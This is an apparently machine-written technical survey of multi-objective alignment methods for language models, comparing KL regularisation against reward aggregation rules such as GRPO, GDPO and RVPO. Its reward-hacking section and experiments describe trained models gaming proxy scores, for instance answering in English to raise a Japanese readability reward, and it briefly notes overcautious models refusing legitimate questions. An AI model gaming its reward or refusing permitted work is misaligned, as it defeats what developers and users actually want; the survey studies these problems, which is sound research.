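# Regularisation-based and aggregation-based approaches to multi-objective alignment of language models

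## How a language model is trained on several aims at once

Multi-objective alignment means training a language model towards several aims at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and brevity. These aims often conflict. In *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, Paunova (2025) gives the example of a customer service chatbot that should answer accurately, refuse dangerous requests, admit uncertainty, save the customer's time and keep to the company's tone. A full explanation makes the answer longer, and a very cautious model refuses legitimate questions.

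Developers have two main ways to include an aim in training. In the aggregation-based approach, they score the model's outputs on that aim and combine the score into the reward that training maximises. In the regularisation-based approach, they use a penalty to keep the model close to other models, chosen because they already have the desired quality.

### Policies, rewards and references

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a *policy* π, which gives a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y for each prompt x. Training moves probability from some responses to others.

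Training needs a score for each response to determine how to adjust the language model. A *reward model* is a second network that scores qualities no simple rule can check. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and train the network to give the preferred responses higher scores. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the gap is 0, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred; if it is 2, the higher-scoring response has about an 88% chance. When an answer is either right or wrong, a *verifier* can replace the reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which the reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known correct one and 0 otherwise.

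The *reference policy*, π_ref, is a fixed model that the trained policy should not stray too far from. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which developers first fine-tune a model on example answers to produce the reference policy, then fit the reward models, and finally run reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses and training adjusts it according to their scores.

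Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on a prompt such as "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I put in its food to make it sleep?" Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores harmlessness, each out of ten, and the policy produces these four responses (the scores are invented for illustration).

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: names a sedative and a dose | 9 | 1 | 10 |
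| B: refuses, with no explanation | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C: advises against drugging the dog, suggests earplugs, a talk with the neighbour and a noise complaint | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| D: mentions that sedatives exist, gives no dose and no alternative | 4 | 4 | 8 |

### The KL-regularised objective

Most training of this kind maximises, for each prompt,

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy produces. Maximising this term alone would put all probability on the highest-scoring response, even if it scores highest only because the reward model is wrong about it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the trained policy. It is zero when the trained policy and the reference policy are identical, and it grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets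 how much the average reward must rise to offset each unit of divergence.

The problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If we write π_opt for the right-hand side and substitute it into the objective, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is π_opt. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) uses the same formula for a single training step, with the current policy as the reference and a step size η in place of 1/β.

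The optimal policy is the reference policy with every response reweighted by its reward. The odds between two responses change by a factor of exp(gap in reward / β). Response C scores 6 points higher than response A in the table, so the odds of C against A grow by a factor of 2.7 with β = 6, and by a factor of 20 with β = 2. A and B tie at 10 points, so the odds between them stay the same whatever β is. If the reference policy produced the sedative answer three times as often as the bare refusal, so does the optimal policy.

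The direction of the divergence matters because KL(π || π_ref) and KL(π_ref || π) are different quantities. The first averages over the trained policy's responses, so it is large when that policy often gives responses that the reference would hardly ever give. It penalises dropping responses much less. A policy that drops responses making up half of the reference's probability, and keeps the relative proportions of the rest, has a divergence of log 2, about 0.7. A policy that always gives one response to which the reference assigned a probability of one in a million has a divergence of about 13.8. With the arguments swapped, completely dropping any response that the reference could give would make the divergence infinite.

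This penalty is therefore small when a model narrows its range of responses and large when it favours responses the base model rarely gives. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which training reweights the responses that the base model can already produce and adds none that have zero probability under it. A real language model gives every response some probability, however tiny, so none is strictly ruled out, but training still can't score a response that never appears in the samples.

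### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it sums over every possible response. Training works from samples instead. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), draws a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and gives each an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

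With the sum as the reward, the four responses about the dog have a mean reward of 11 and a standard deviation of 3. Their rewards differ from the mean by −1, −1, +5 and −3. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.33 for the sedative answer, −0.33 for the refusal, +1.67 for the answer with alternatives (response C) and −1 for the vague one. The update raises the probability of every token in response C and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three, and clipping limits how far a single update can go. If a verifier scored the responses instead and only one were correct, the correct one would get an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The group mean replaces the second network that the older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) uses to estimate the expected reward.

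In GRPO, DeepSeek added the KL penalty directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, rather than subtracting it from the reward before this calculation. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore rescales the reward but not the penalty, so the same β weighs more, relative to the original scores, on prompts where those scores are widely spread. If all the responses in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and only the penalty remains. Because of this rescaling, values of β are hard to compare between systems. *DeepSeekMath* reports a β of 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 0.001 for DeepSeek's later reasoning model.

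### The Pareto front and reward hacking

One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every aim and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes it as the trade-offs from which no objective can improve unless another suffers. In the table, D is off the front because C beats it on both scores, while A, B and C are on the front because no other answer dominates them. The definition strictly applies to policies and their average scores. A policy that compromises by giving the sedative answer half the time and the refusal half the time averages 4.5 and 5.5, well below C on both scores.

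The weights given to the aims determine which point on the front to choose. With equal weights, C scores highest. If helpfulness carries more than 0.8 of the total weight, the sedative answer scores highest, and if helpfulness carries less than 0.125, the bare refusal does.

Whatever its weight, a score can also fail because it is a poor measure of what the designers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of this problem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call the score that training optimises the proxy, and what the designers really want the true reward. The pair is *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. In their example, a robot should clean three rooms, each worth one point of true reward, but the proxy counts only the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom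 and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so gives every policy the same value. Practically every imperfect reward model is therefore hackable in this sense. However, this means only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, and training may not find that change. Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition "arguably too strict". *Reward hacking* as an event is narrower, and occurs when the optimised score rises during training while what the designers wanted gets worse.

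*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below that of the base policy. If true reward climbs from 50 to 70 and then falls to 60 while the score keeps rising, the fall is hacking by the first standard but not by the second, because true reward is still above its starting value.

Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is symmetric, so it also covers two aims that are both measured accurately. The policy "always give the sedative answer" scores higher than "always refuse" on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness. Training on either aim alone can damage the other, even if every reward model is accurate.

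### The two approaches defined

*Aggregation* combines the reward signals r₁ to r_M into one score with some function f, and maximises

E[f(r₁, …, r_M)] − β KL(π || π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model. Every aim sits inside f. The penalty is there to keep training stable and the text sensible, and it would be the same whatever the aims were. The simplest f is the weighted sum, w₁r₁ + … + w_M r_M, which *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes as the typical approach.

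The *regularisation-based approach* maximises one reward signal, or none, and puts the remaining aims into the choice of reference policies π₁ to π_K:

E[r] − β₁ KL(π || π₁) − … − β_K KL(π || π_K)

In the dog example, a developer might reward only helpfulness and use a model already tuned for safety as the reference. Suppose this model gives the sedative answer with probability 0.001 and answer C with probability 0.3, and the helpfulness reward is 2 points higher for the sedative answer. With β = 1, the optimal policy still gives C about 40 times as often as the sedative answer. With β = 0.2, it gives the sedative answer about 70 times as often as C. Lowering β weakens the safety aim because that aim enters only through the penalty.

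A variant of the same approach uses a margin instead of a reference policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, and a developer can require the preferred response to score higher by an amount that depends on the other aims. The closed-form solution multiplies the reference policy by an exponentiated reward, which suggests that an aim can sometimes move from one term to the other without changing the optimum.

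"Regularisation" here always means a penalty on the policy's distance from reference policies. The literature uses the word for other things too:

- Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, penalise the spread between a response's scores on different aims. This changes how the scores combine, so it is a form of aggregation.
- Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise the size of the gradient, to steer training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate.
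- *MATO* (2026) keeps the weights on the aims near those the user first chose, and *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) keeps them near their values at the previous training step.

### Other ways of dividing the field

Published taxonomies divide these methods differently. Paunova sorts 47 methods into four categories: reward decomposition, multi-objective reinforcement learning, constraint-based alignment (which sets a minimum for some aims) and variants of DPO. Lu and Jiang separate methods that combine rewards from methods that combine gradients, the directions in which each aim would push the model's parameters. Lee and colleagues classify methods by the number of models they need: one for every set of weights a user might want, one for every aim, or a single model that takes the weights in its prompt. The survey *Alignment Tuning for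 Large Language Models* (2026) groups methods by the stage of the pipeline they change: writing the responses, evaluating them or optimising the policy.

These schemes sometimes classify the same method differently. Paunova describes MORLHF as a single model that takes the weights as an input, while Lee and colleagues list it as one model per set of weights. None of the schemes sorts methods by whether an aim is part of the reward or the penalty.

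Systems usually combine regularisation and aggregation, because the standard pipeline has a term for each. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), both about training models for mathematics, are exceptions. Both leave out the KL penalty, which *AgentMath* does to encourage exploration. For systems with both terms, it is useful to ask which term serves which aim.

According to *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025), Meta balanced two reward models when it trained Llama 2-Chat with PPO. In the last stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added together rule-based rewards for correct and properly formatted answers, scores from reward models, and a reward for staying in one language. Each general prompt came from either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset and received only the matching score, so no weight traded off helpfulness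 against safety within a single response.

DeepSeek's recipe for R1 also included a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001, and in the first stage DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps. Such a penalty slows changes to the policy between replacements but does not tie it to its starting point. All the aims that DeepSeek named were in the reward, so R1 is an aggregation system that also uses a KL penalty.

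## The case for combining reward signals into one score

Developers with several reward signals commonly add them together, as DeepSeek did for R1. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed weighted sum as simple and compatible with standard optimisers such as PPO and GRPO. These algorithms need one number per response, regardless of how many signals went into it.

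Developers can also measure each aim in whatever way suits it, such as a verifier for correctness, a token count for length and a reward model for harmlessness. If they plot each signal during training, they can see when one falls while the total rises. The weights make the intended trade-off explicit, so anyone can read and dispute it. If the harmlessness model is faulty, developers can replace it without retraining the other reward models, although they must train the policy again.

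How far these advantages hold in practice depends on the rule for combining the signals.

### The weighted sum

f = w₁r₁ + … + w_M r_M

A sum makes sense only if the signals have comparable scales. In the dog example, both scores were out of ten, and response C, the answer with alternatives, had the highest total. Suppose the harmlessness model scored the same judgements from 0 to 1 instead. With equal weights, the totals become 9.1 for the sedative answer (A), 1.0 for the refusal (B), 7.9 for C and 4.4 for the vague answer (D). GRPO then gives the sedative answer the largest advantage, +1.10, compared with +0.73 for C. A weight of 10 on harmlessness would restore the original totals.

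The range of a scale matters less than how much the scores vary within a group. If every helpfulness score for a prompt lay between 7.0 and 7.2, a correctness score of 0 or 1 would decide the ranking, even though its scale is ten times shorter. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. For uncorrelated signals and very large groups, the correlation between a signal and the GRPO advantage is the signal's standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two signals have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the first. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, warns that this can also happen to signals with substantial weights.

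A fixed weight can correct a fixed difference in spread, but the spread differs between prompts and changes as the policy improves. In practice, developers choose weights by trying several. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, tried nine weights for their baseline, a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, and kept the best. Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training, giving more weight to signals that lag behind, because they found that fixed weights can cause reward hacking even when every signal is valid.

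In a weighted sum, gains on other objectives can offset even a severe failure on one, and they do so at a constant rate. With equal weights, a one-point gain in helpfulness offsets a one-point loss in harmlessness, whether harmlessness falls from 10 to 9 or from 1 to 0.

### Normalising each signal first

Ichihara and colleagues proposed normalising every signal within the group before adding:

advantage = Σᵢ (rᵢ − mean of rᵢ in the group) / standard deviation of rᵢ in the group

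This gives the same result whether harmlessness is scored from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 10. In the dog example, C gets +1.41, the sedative answer −0.18, the refusal −0.39 and the vague answer −0.84. If two signals are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original spreads.

The sedative answer and the refusal tied under the plain sum, but after normalising, the sedative answer is slightly ahead. This lead depends on the four scores that happen to be in the group. Normalising removes differences of scale but adds no information about which aim matters more.

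Ichihara and colleagues first tested the method, MO-GRPO, on a simulated choice between 50 options with three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three.

They then trained three small language models to translate English into readable Japanese. The two rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and jReadability, a measure of how easy Japanese text is to read. The untrained models had similar average scores on both, but jReadability varied more during training. GRPO raised the readability score of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had started to answer in English, which avoids difficult Japanese words. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred its output to the untrained model's in only 35.6% of cases.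 MO-GRPO raised readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66, and the judge preferred the trained model's output in 68.8% of cases.

English-to-Chinese translation failed in the same way. GRPO-trained Llama gave non-Chinese output 68.7% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the untrained model and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for non-Chinese text to the readability reward, GRPO's rate of non-Chinese output fell to 1.2%, and the judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. This supports the claim that developers can fix one signal without changing the others. It also means much of MO-GRPO's advantage came from protecting training against a badly designed reward. Normalising with fixed means and standard deviations estimated from older data prevented the failure almost as well, so Ichihara and colleagues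 concluded that using a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it for every group.

The last experiment by Ichihara and colleagues paired a reward model that favours long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference text. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers think staying near the starting model is correct when two equally important rewards oppose each other. But training then achieved almost nothing, and a developer who cared more about one reward would need unequal weights, which they left to future work.

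*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) arrives at nearly the same formula from a different problem. Summing rewards before normalising them can give different outcomes the same advantage. Take two responses to a prompt and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If the better response earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. After GRPO normalises the totals, the advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases. (Liu and colleagues use n − 1 in the standard deviation and get −0.71 and +0.71.) Normalising each reward before adding gives −1 and +1 in the first case but −2 and +2 in the second, so the response that earned both rewards is reinforced more strongly.

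Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO separates responses that reach the same total in different ways, but their example does not show this when the rewards have equal weights. Two responses earn only one of the rewards and a third earns only the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all 0. GDPO's advantages are also 0, because each response's normalised scores on the two rewards cancel. The effect does appear in a group where one response is correct but badly formatted, two are well formatted but wrong, and a fourth is neither correct nor well formatted. GRPO gives the first three equal advantages, whereas normalising each reward first gives 0.73 to the correct response and 0.42 to each well-formatted one, because correctness is rarer in the group. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves in general that summing rewards before normalising discards every difference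 between responses that leaves the weighted total unchanged.

Unlike MO-GRPO, GDPO multiplies each normalised score by a weight and normalises the result again across the whole training batch, so that the updates do not grow with the number of rewards. Without the second normalisation, training occasionally failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks:

- In tool calling, they rewarded correct calls (−3 to 3) and correct format (0 or 1). Averaged over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, a simpler remedy, left the model with 0% correct formatting.
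- In mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. It produced fewer overlong responses in all fifteen.
- In programming, with rewards for passing tests, length and running without errors, the two methods passed about the same share of tests. GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses. On the CodeContests benchmark, bugs fell from 3.9% to 2.5% and overlong responses from 19.3% to 15.8%.

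The gains in mathematics are relative to GRPO, not to the models before training. On AIME, the hardest of the benchmarks, both methods reduced the accuracy of all three models. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO, while the share of its responses that were too long fell from 85.6% to 2.1% and 0.2% respectively. GDPO therefore shortened responses with a smaller loss of accuracy than GRPO.

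The same experiments weaken the claim that weights make the trade-off explicit. Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. The share of overlong responses on AIME barely changed with either method, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Keeping a response short is much easier than solving a competition problem, so the models learned it first at almost any weight. Changing the weights had more predictable effects when Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers.

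Other developers adopted GDPO within months. *APE* (2026) describes using it to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) describes using it to train a search agent.

Normalising each signal treats one standard deviation on any aim as equal in value to one standard deviation on any other, for every prompt. Helpfulness scores of 7.00, 7.00, 7.01 and 7.01 become −1, −1, +1 and +1, exactly as scores of 2, 2, 9 and 9 would. If the difference of 0.01 is noise, it influences training as much as a real difference would. Because the rule still adds the normalised scores, a large success on one aim can offset a large failure on another.

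### Adding the logarithms of probabilities

Wang and colleagues also summed rewards, but used different ones. They wanted the trained policy to match the starting model's distribution over responses, conditional on the response being good in every respect. Because the closed-form solution multiplies the starting policy by exp(reward/β), the right reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. With β = 1, the policy then matches the conditional distribution exactly. Other values of β strengthen or weaken the preference for good responses.

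To define "good", they choose a reference response for each aim and call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of the reference response and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The combined score is

f = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(r_M − r_M,ref)

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. So f is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every aim, provided the judgements are independent given the prompt and response. If people who find an answer unhelpful also tend to find it harmful, the true probability that it is good on both aims is higher than the product.

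Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, so a plain sum would favour neither. Their chances of beating the reference on both aims are 81% and about 45%, so with β = 1 the log-sigmoid rule raises the odds of the balanced response relative to the other by a factor of 1.8.

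The transformation also limits the benefit of improving a response that is already good. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies a response's odds by 10 under the raw reward, but by only 1.01 under the transformed one. Improving a response that just meets the reference can add at most log 2, about 0.69, to its score, while far below the reference each lost point of reward lowers the score by about one point. Success on other aims therefore cannot offset a severe failure on one.

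Wang and colleagues tested the rule on a small PaLM 2 model, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a response as a win if a larger evaluator model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both aims. They trained at several strengths of the KL penalty. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum of raw rewards at every distance from the starting model. It also won more often in best-of-k sampling, which draws k responses and keeps the highest-scoring one without any training. They attribute the improvement close to the starting model mainly to the logical AND, because there is little reward hacking to prevent there.

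The rule requires rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale, so it suits preference-based reward models but not verifiers that output 0 or 1. Its results also depend heavily on the choice of reference. In a test on helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues got worse results with a constant reference of 0 than with the raw reward.

Developers choose reference responses instead of weights. When optimising for a single aim, Wang and colleagues used variants of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness and the 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores for helpfulness. If we treat the scores in the dog example as Bradley–Terry rewards and set both references at 5, the sedative answer has a 1.8% chance of being good on both aims and the refusal 0.7%. If we raise the harmlessness reference to 8, the chances become 0.09% and 0.6%, so the refusal scores higher. A reference level may be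 easier to discuss than a weight, since it describes a response that would be good enough.

### The minimum rule and RVPO

The strictest rule gives each response its worst score:

f = min(r₁, …, r_M)

When the combined score is the minimum of the individual scores, a high score on one objective cannot make up for a low score on another. This rule has no explicit weights, but the scale of each score still affects how much it counts. If harmlessness ran from 0 to 1 and helpfulness from 0 to 10, the minimum would nearly always be the harmlessness score, and helpfulness would hardly affect the result.

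RVPO, which Montero and colleagues developed at Apple, avoids this by normalising each signal within the group, as GDPO does. It then replaces the average of the normalised scores z₁ to z_M with a soft minimum:

advantage = −(1/k) log[(e^(−kz₁) + … + e^(−kz_M)) / M]

This combined score approaches the average as k approaches 0, which gives GDPO, and approaches the minimum as k grows. For small k, it is roughly the average minus k/2 times the variance of the response's scores across the aims, so if two responses have the same average, the one with more even scores gets the higher combined score. The lowest score also has the most influence on the update. For the sedative answer, harmlessness carries 93% of the weight when k = 1.

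The rules rank the four responses about the dog differently. The log-sigmoid row uses references of 5, and the RVPO row omits the final normalisation across the batch.

| Rule | A: sedative | B: refusal | C: alternatives | D: vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 16 | 8 |
| Each signal normalised, then added | −0.18 | −0.39 | 1.41 | −0.84 |
| Log-sigmoid | −4.04 | −5.01 | −0.15 | −2.63 |
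| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| RVPO, k = 1 | −0.74 | −0.86 | 0.70 | −0.43 |

C ranks first under every rule. The vague answer ranks last under the two kinds of addition but second under the other three rules, because it scores 4 on both aims, while the sedative answer and the refusal each fail completely on one. Many safety teams would still prefer a bare refusal to a vague mention of sedatives. They would object to treating the two aims alike, which a stricter rule for combining them would not fix.

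Montero and colleagues tested RVPO on medical questions. Each question came with 5 to 17 criteria, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether a response met each one. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models for 300 steps with five random seeds and scored them on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 5,000 questions. The table gives the average score at each run's best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Method | 7B, best | 7B, final | 14B, best | 14B, final |
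|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, GRPO | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| One overall score from the judge, GRPO | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| GDPO | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Minimum | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| RVPO | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

The methods' best checkpoints have fairly similar scores. The methods differ more at the end of training, when several have lost most of their gains, though final scores also vary widely between seeds. RVPO kept more of its gains than GDPO at every model size. At 7 billion parameters, however, asking the judge for a single overall score, without combining any signals, did slightly better by the end.

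GDPO did worse than the weighted sum at the best checkpoint for both sizes. One possible reason is that Montero and colleagues multiplied the scores by the criterion weights before normalising. The dataset marks some criteria as essential and others as optional, with weights such as 1.0 and 0.3. Normalising cancels these weights completely, since a criterion with values 0 and 0.3 ends up with the same normalised scores as one with values 0 and 1. In a single 7B run, applying the weights after normalising raised GDPO's final score from 0.026 to 0.213, just above the 0.204 of the RVPO run it was compared with. One run isn't conclusive, but applying the weights after normalising may prevent the late collapse as effectively as a soft minimum.

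On tool calling, RVPO learned the required format faster than GDPO but was no more accurate on the benchmark afterwards.

Giving more weight to the lowest score also gives more weight to errors in that score. Montero and colleagues effectively replaced the judge's verdicts on one criterion with coin flips and measured how much weight the criterion received. Its weight rose from 0.92 to 2.10 times an equal share with the minimum rule, but only from 1.01 to 1.19 with RVPO. The noise had no detectable effect on HealthBench scores in either case.

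RVPO's results are sensitive to k, which developers have to choose. In single 7B runs with different settings, the final score ranged from 0.000 to 0.204. Without a separate development set, Montero and colleagues chose a schedule that raises k from 0.5 to 2.0 during training. They used the same schedule for the other two model sizes, where RVPO again had the highest final score. If some aims matter more than others, developers still need to weight them, and must apply the weights after normalising.

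### Reward models that output several attributes

All these rules take separate signals as input. Developers can train one network to score several attributes separately, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, instead of training a reward model for each aim. They train it on responses that people or another model have rated on every attribute, minimising the squared difference between the network's scores and the ratings.

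Ratings of individual attributes are harder to collect than preferences between two responses, so attribute models often have less data and judge responses less accurately. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a single network on both kinds of data. It has two output layers on top of a shared language model. One learns a single preference score from pairs, and the other learns the attribute scores from ratings. The training loss is the sum of the two layers' losses, and the pairs and ratings can come from different prompts.

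Zhang and colleagues found that adding preference pairs improved a reward model's attribute scores, and that adding ratings improved its preference score. They used RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Adding 40,000 preference pairs to 20,000 rated responses raised the result for the attribute scores of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 66.0 to 79.9. With the same data and a smaller Gemma model, adding the ratings raised the result for the preference score from 64.2 to 71.0. The researchers argue that the ratings make the shared layers distinguish finer differences in quality, while the preference pairs correct which responses those layers treat as better overall.

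Training two separate models and combining their outputs worked less well. In a best-of-n test on prompts unlike the training data, the combination did worse than the preference model alone, because the attribute model was too weak. The jointly trained network did better than both, whether Zhang and colleagues used its preference score alone or averaged it with the attribute scores. Training on the attributes can therefore improve a reward even if the developer leaves the attribute scores out of it.

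Zhang and colleagues also report that their 7-billion-parameter model scores 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 88.8 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings. The smaller model was trained on the preference pairs as well, so the comparison shows the value of the extra data more than the value of the design.

A model with several outputs still needs a rule for combining them. In most of their tests, Zhang and colleagues take the plain average. This treats a point on one attribute's scale as worth a point on every other, so a high score for coherence can hide a low one for correctness. For the comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model, they trained an additional small network on the preference pairs to choose the weights for each prompt. The weights are then learned from annotators' choices between whole responses, and the developer no longer sets the trade-off directly.

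## The case for putting aims into the regularisation term

Every rule in the previous section needs a separate score for each aim, but some aims are easier to demonstrate than to score. A company may already have a chat model with the right tone, or a safety-tuned model that answers questions about drugs well, but no reward model that reliably measures either quality. It can then use the model it has as the reference policy. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) points out that many good open models have already had alignment training, so a developer can take one and train it further on whatever aim it lacks.

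A reference policy also gives feedback on each token. A reward model usually gives one number for a whole response, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token in it. The log-ratio log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) is a sum with one term for each token. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard PPO set-up, in which training subtracts β times each token's log-ratio from that token's reward. Suppose a response about the neighbour's dog recommends earplugs and then names a sedative. A harmlessness model would give the whole response a low score, and the update would make the advice about earplugs less likely too. A safety-tuned reference would give low probabilities mainly to the tokens that name the drug and the dose, so those tokens would receive most of the penalty.

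Putting aims into the regularisation term also gives the policy fewer reward scores to exploit. A policy can raise its score from a reward model by producing responses that the model scores too highly, but it can eliminate a KL penalty only by matching the reference. The approach does not correct errors in the remaining reward, and the policy still picks up the faults of a bad reference.

### Several reference policies

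With K reference policies, let β be the total strength of the penalty and α₁ to α_K the share of each reference, with the shares adding up to 1. Training maximises

E[r] − β [α₁ KL(π || π₁) + … + α_K KL(π || π_K)]

Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, gave the first exact solution. The derivation is short:

1. Each divergence is the average of log π − log π_k over the trained policy's responses. Because the shares add up to 1, the weighted sum of divergences is the average of log π − (α₁ log π₁ + … + α_K log π_K).
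2. The part in brackets is the logarithm of π₁^α₁ × … × π_K^α_K, the weighted geometric mean of the references' probabilities.
3. These geometric means don't add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing them by their sum, F(x), gives a proper policy, π_mix.

The weighted sum of divergences therefore equals

KL(π || π_mix) − log F(x)

Since F(x) does not depend on π, the K penalties have the same effect as one penalty towards the normalised geometric mixture, π_mix. The optimal policy is π_mix reweighted by exp(r/β), as with a single reference. The term −log F(x) is the part of the divergence that no policy can remove. It is zero when all the references agree and positive when they disagree.

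The table shows the result for two references with equal shares. The probabilities in the first two columns are invented, and for simplicity the four responses about the dog are the only possible ones.

| Response | Safety-tuned model | Helpfulness-tuned model | Geometric mixture | Harmonic mixture | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sedative | 0.1% | 50% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 25% |
| B: refusal | 59.9% | 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.4% | 30% |
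| C: alternatives | 30% | 40% | 70.3% | 76.8% | 35% |
| D: vague | 10% | 9.9% | 20.2% | 22.3% | 10% |

The geometric mixture gives C a probability of 70%, although neither model gives it more than 40%, and no reward model was involved. When there is no reward, the mixture is the optimal policy, which is the idea behind multi-teacher distillation. The mixture favours responses on which the reference models agree, whether or not those responses are good. The vague answer therefore also doubles its share, because both models sometimes give it.

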